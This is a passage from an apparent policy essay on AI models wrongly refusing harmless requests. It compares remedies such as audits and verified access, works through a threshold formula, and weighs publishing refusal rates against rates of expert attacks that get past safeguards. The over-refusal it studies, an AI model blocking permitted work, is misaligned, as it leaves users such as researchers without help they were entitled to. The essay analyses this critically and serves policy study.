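| Visible notices | Useful | Useful if they name only the subject | Useful if they name only the subject |
| Verified access | Too much effort for most users | Useful for regular professionals | Useful with close vetting |
| Audits of sampled refusals | Useful | Useful if reviewers can ask the user | Can find plainly harmless requests, but not measure the danger |
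| Random release | Useful | Only for low-risk work | Unacceptable |
| Customer liability | Useful | Only up to what the customer can pay | Ineffective |

The comparison is more accurate for wrongful refusals than for harmful answers. In both industries, the firm that refuses bears little of the immediate loss, a small group of heavy users bears much of it, and the firm's records include the refusal but not the resulting loss. An AI provider has an advantage in assessing that loss because its reviewers can read the request.

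Providers can still reduce wrongful refusals on the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic did not need to estimate the likelihood of an attack before narrowing its biology classifier in August. Such changes remove the mistakes that are easiest to recognize. Whether to answer the remaining requests, such as those from a laboratory that works on live viruses, depends on who is asking, and verified access is the only one of these remedies that addresses that directly.

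### Would revealing the cost weaken safeguards?

Measuring wrongful refusals could make providers too lenient. A company can measure them in a few weeks and compare its results with its rivals', but it may never learn how many attacks its safeguards prevented. Sales staff and customers will then find it easier to argue for a looser threshold, because the company will have figures only for the harm that refusals cause.

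Customers have already shown that they can get a safety policy changed. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic dropped the requirement after enterprise customers complained that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. The change may turn out to have reduced safety only a little, but it also came soon after OpenAI's competing offer. The post on destructive refusals similarly predicts that businesses will leave careful AI companies for less careful ones if refusals disrupt their systems.

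The threshold formula shows when this worry is justified. Publishing the figures would raise *a*, the provider's share of the loss from wrongful refusals, but would not change *b*, its share of the harm from harmful answers. Suppose *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the costs stay at $40 and $20,000. The threshold based on everyone's losses is 0.2%.

| Provider's share of the harm (*b*) | Threshold before | Threshold after |
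|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| One-twentieth | 0.4% | 2% |

A provider that bears all of the harm was ten times too strict, and publishing refusal figures brings it much closer to the right threshold. A provider that bears a twentieth of the harm was already twice as lenient as it should be, and publishing the figures raises that to ten times. Publishing is therefore safest in subjects where lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity already make harmful answers expensive for the provider.

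Providers could make their refusal figures less misleading by reporting wrongful refusals and missed attacks together. Suppose a company cuts wrongful refusals of security questions from 4% to 2%, while the share of expert attacks that get past its safeguards rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The drop in refusals looks like an improvement on its own. A customer or regulator who sees both figures can tell that the company may simply have loosened its threshold, because a better classifier would have reduced wrongful refusals without letting more attacks through.

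The first figure will be more reliable than the second, because testers can count refusals of harmless questions by the thousand but find serious weaknesses so rarely that chance can double or halve the measured rate. If the company publishes the second figure, attackers could also use it to choose which provider to try first. The company could instead publish only a range and the severity of the worst weakness found, and give the details to outside evaluators. Anthropic designed its jailbreak scale partly so that companies and governments could discuss such weaknesses in the same terms.

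Secrecy doesn't remove the commercial pressure either. The engineer and the biologists already know that Claude refused them, and some of them have switched models or written about it. Without published figures, a provider hears mostly from large customers and angry bloggers, and may loosen the safeguards that annoy them most. With an audit, it could instead find the refusals that do the most damage for the least protection, which may affect people who never complained.
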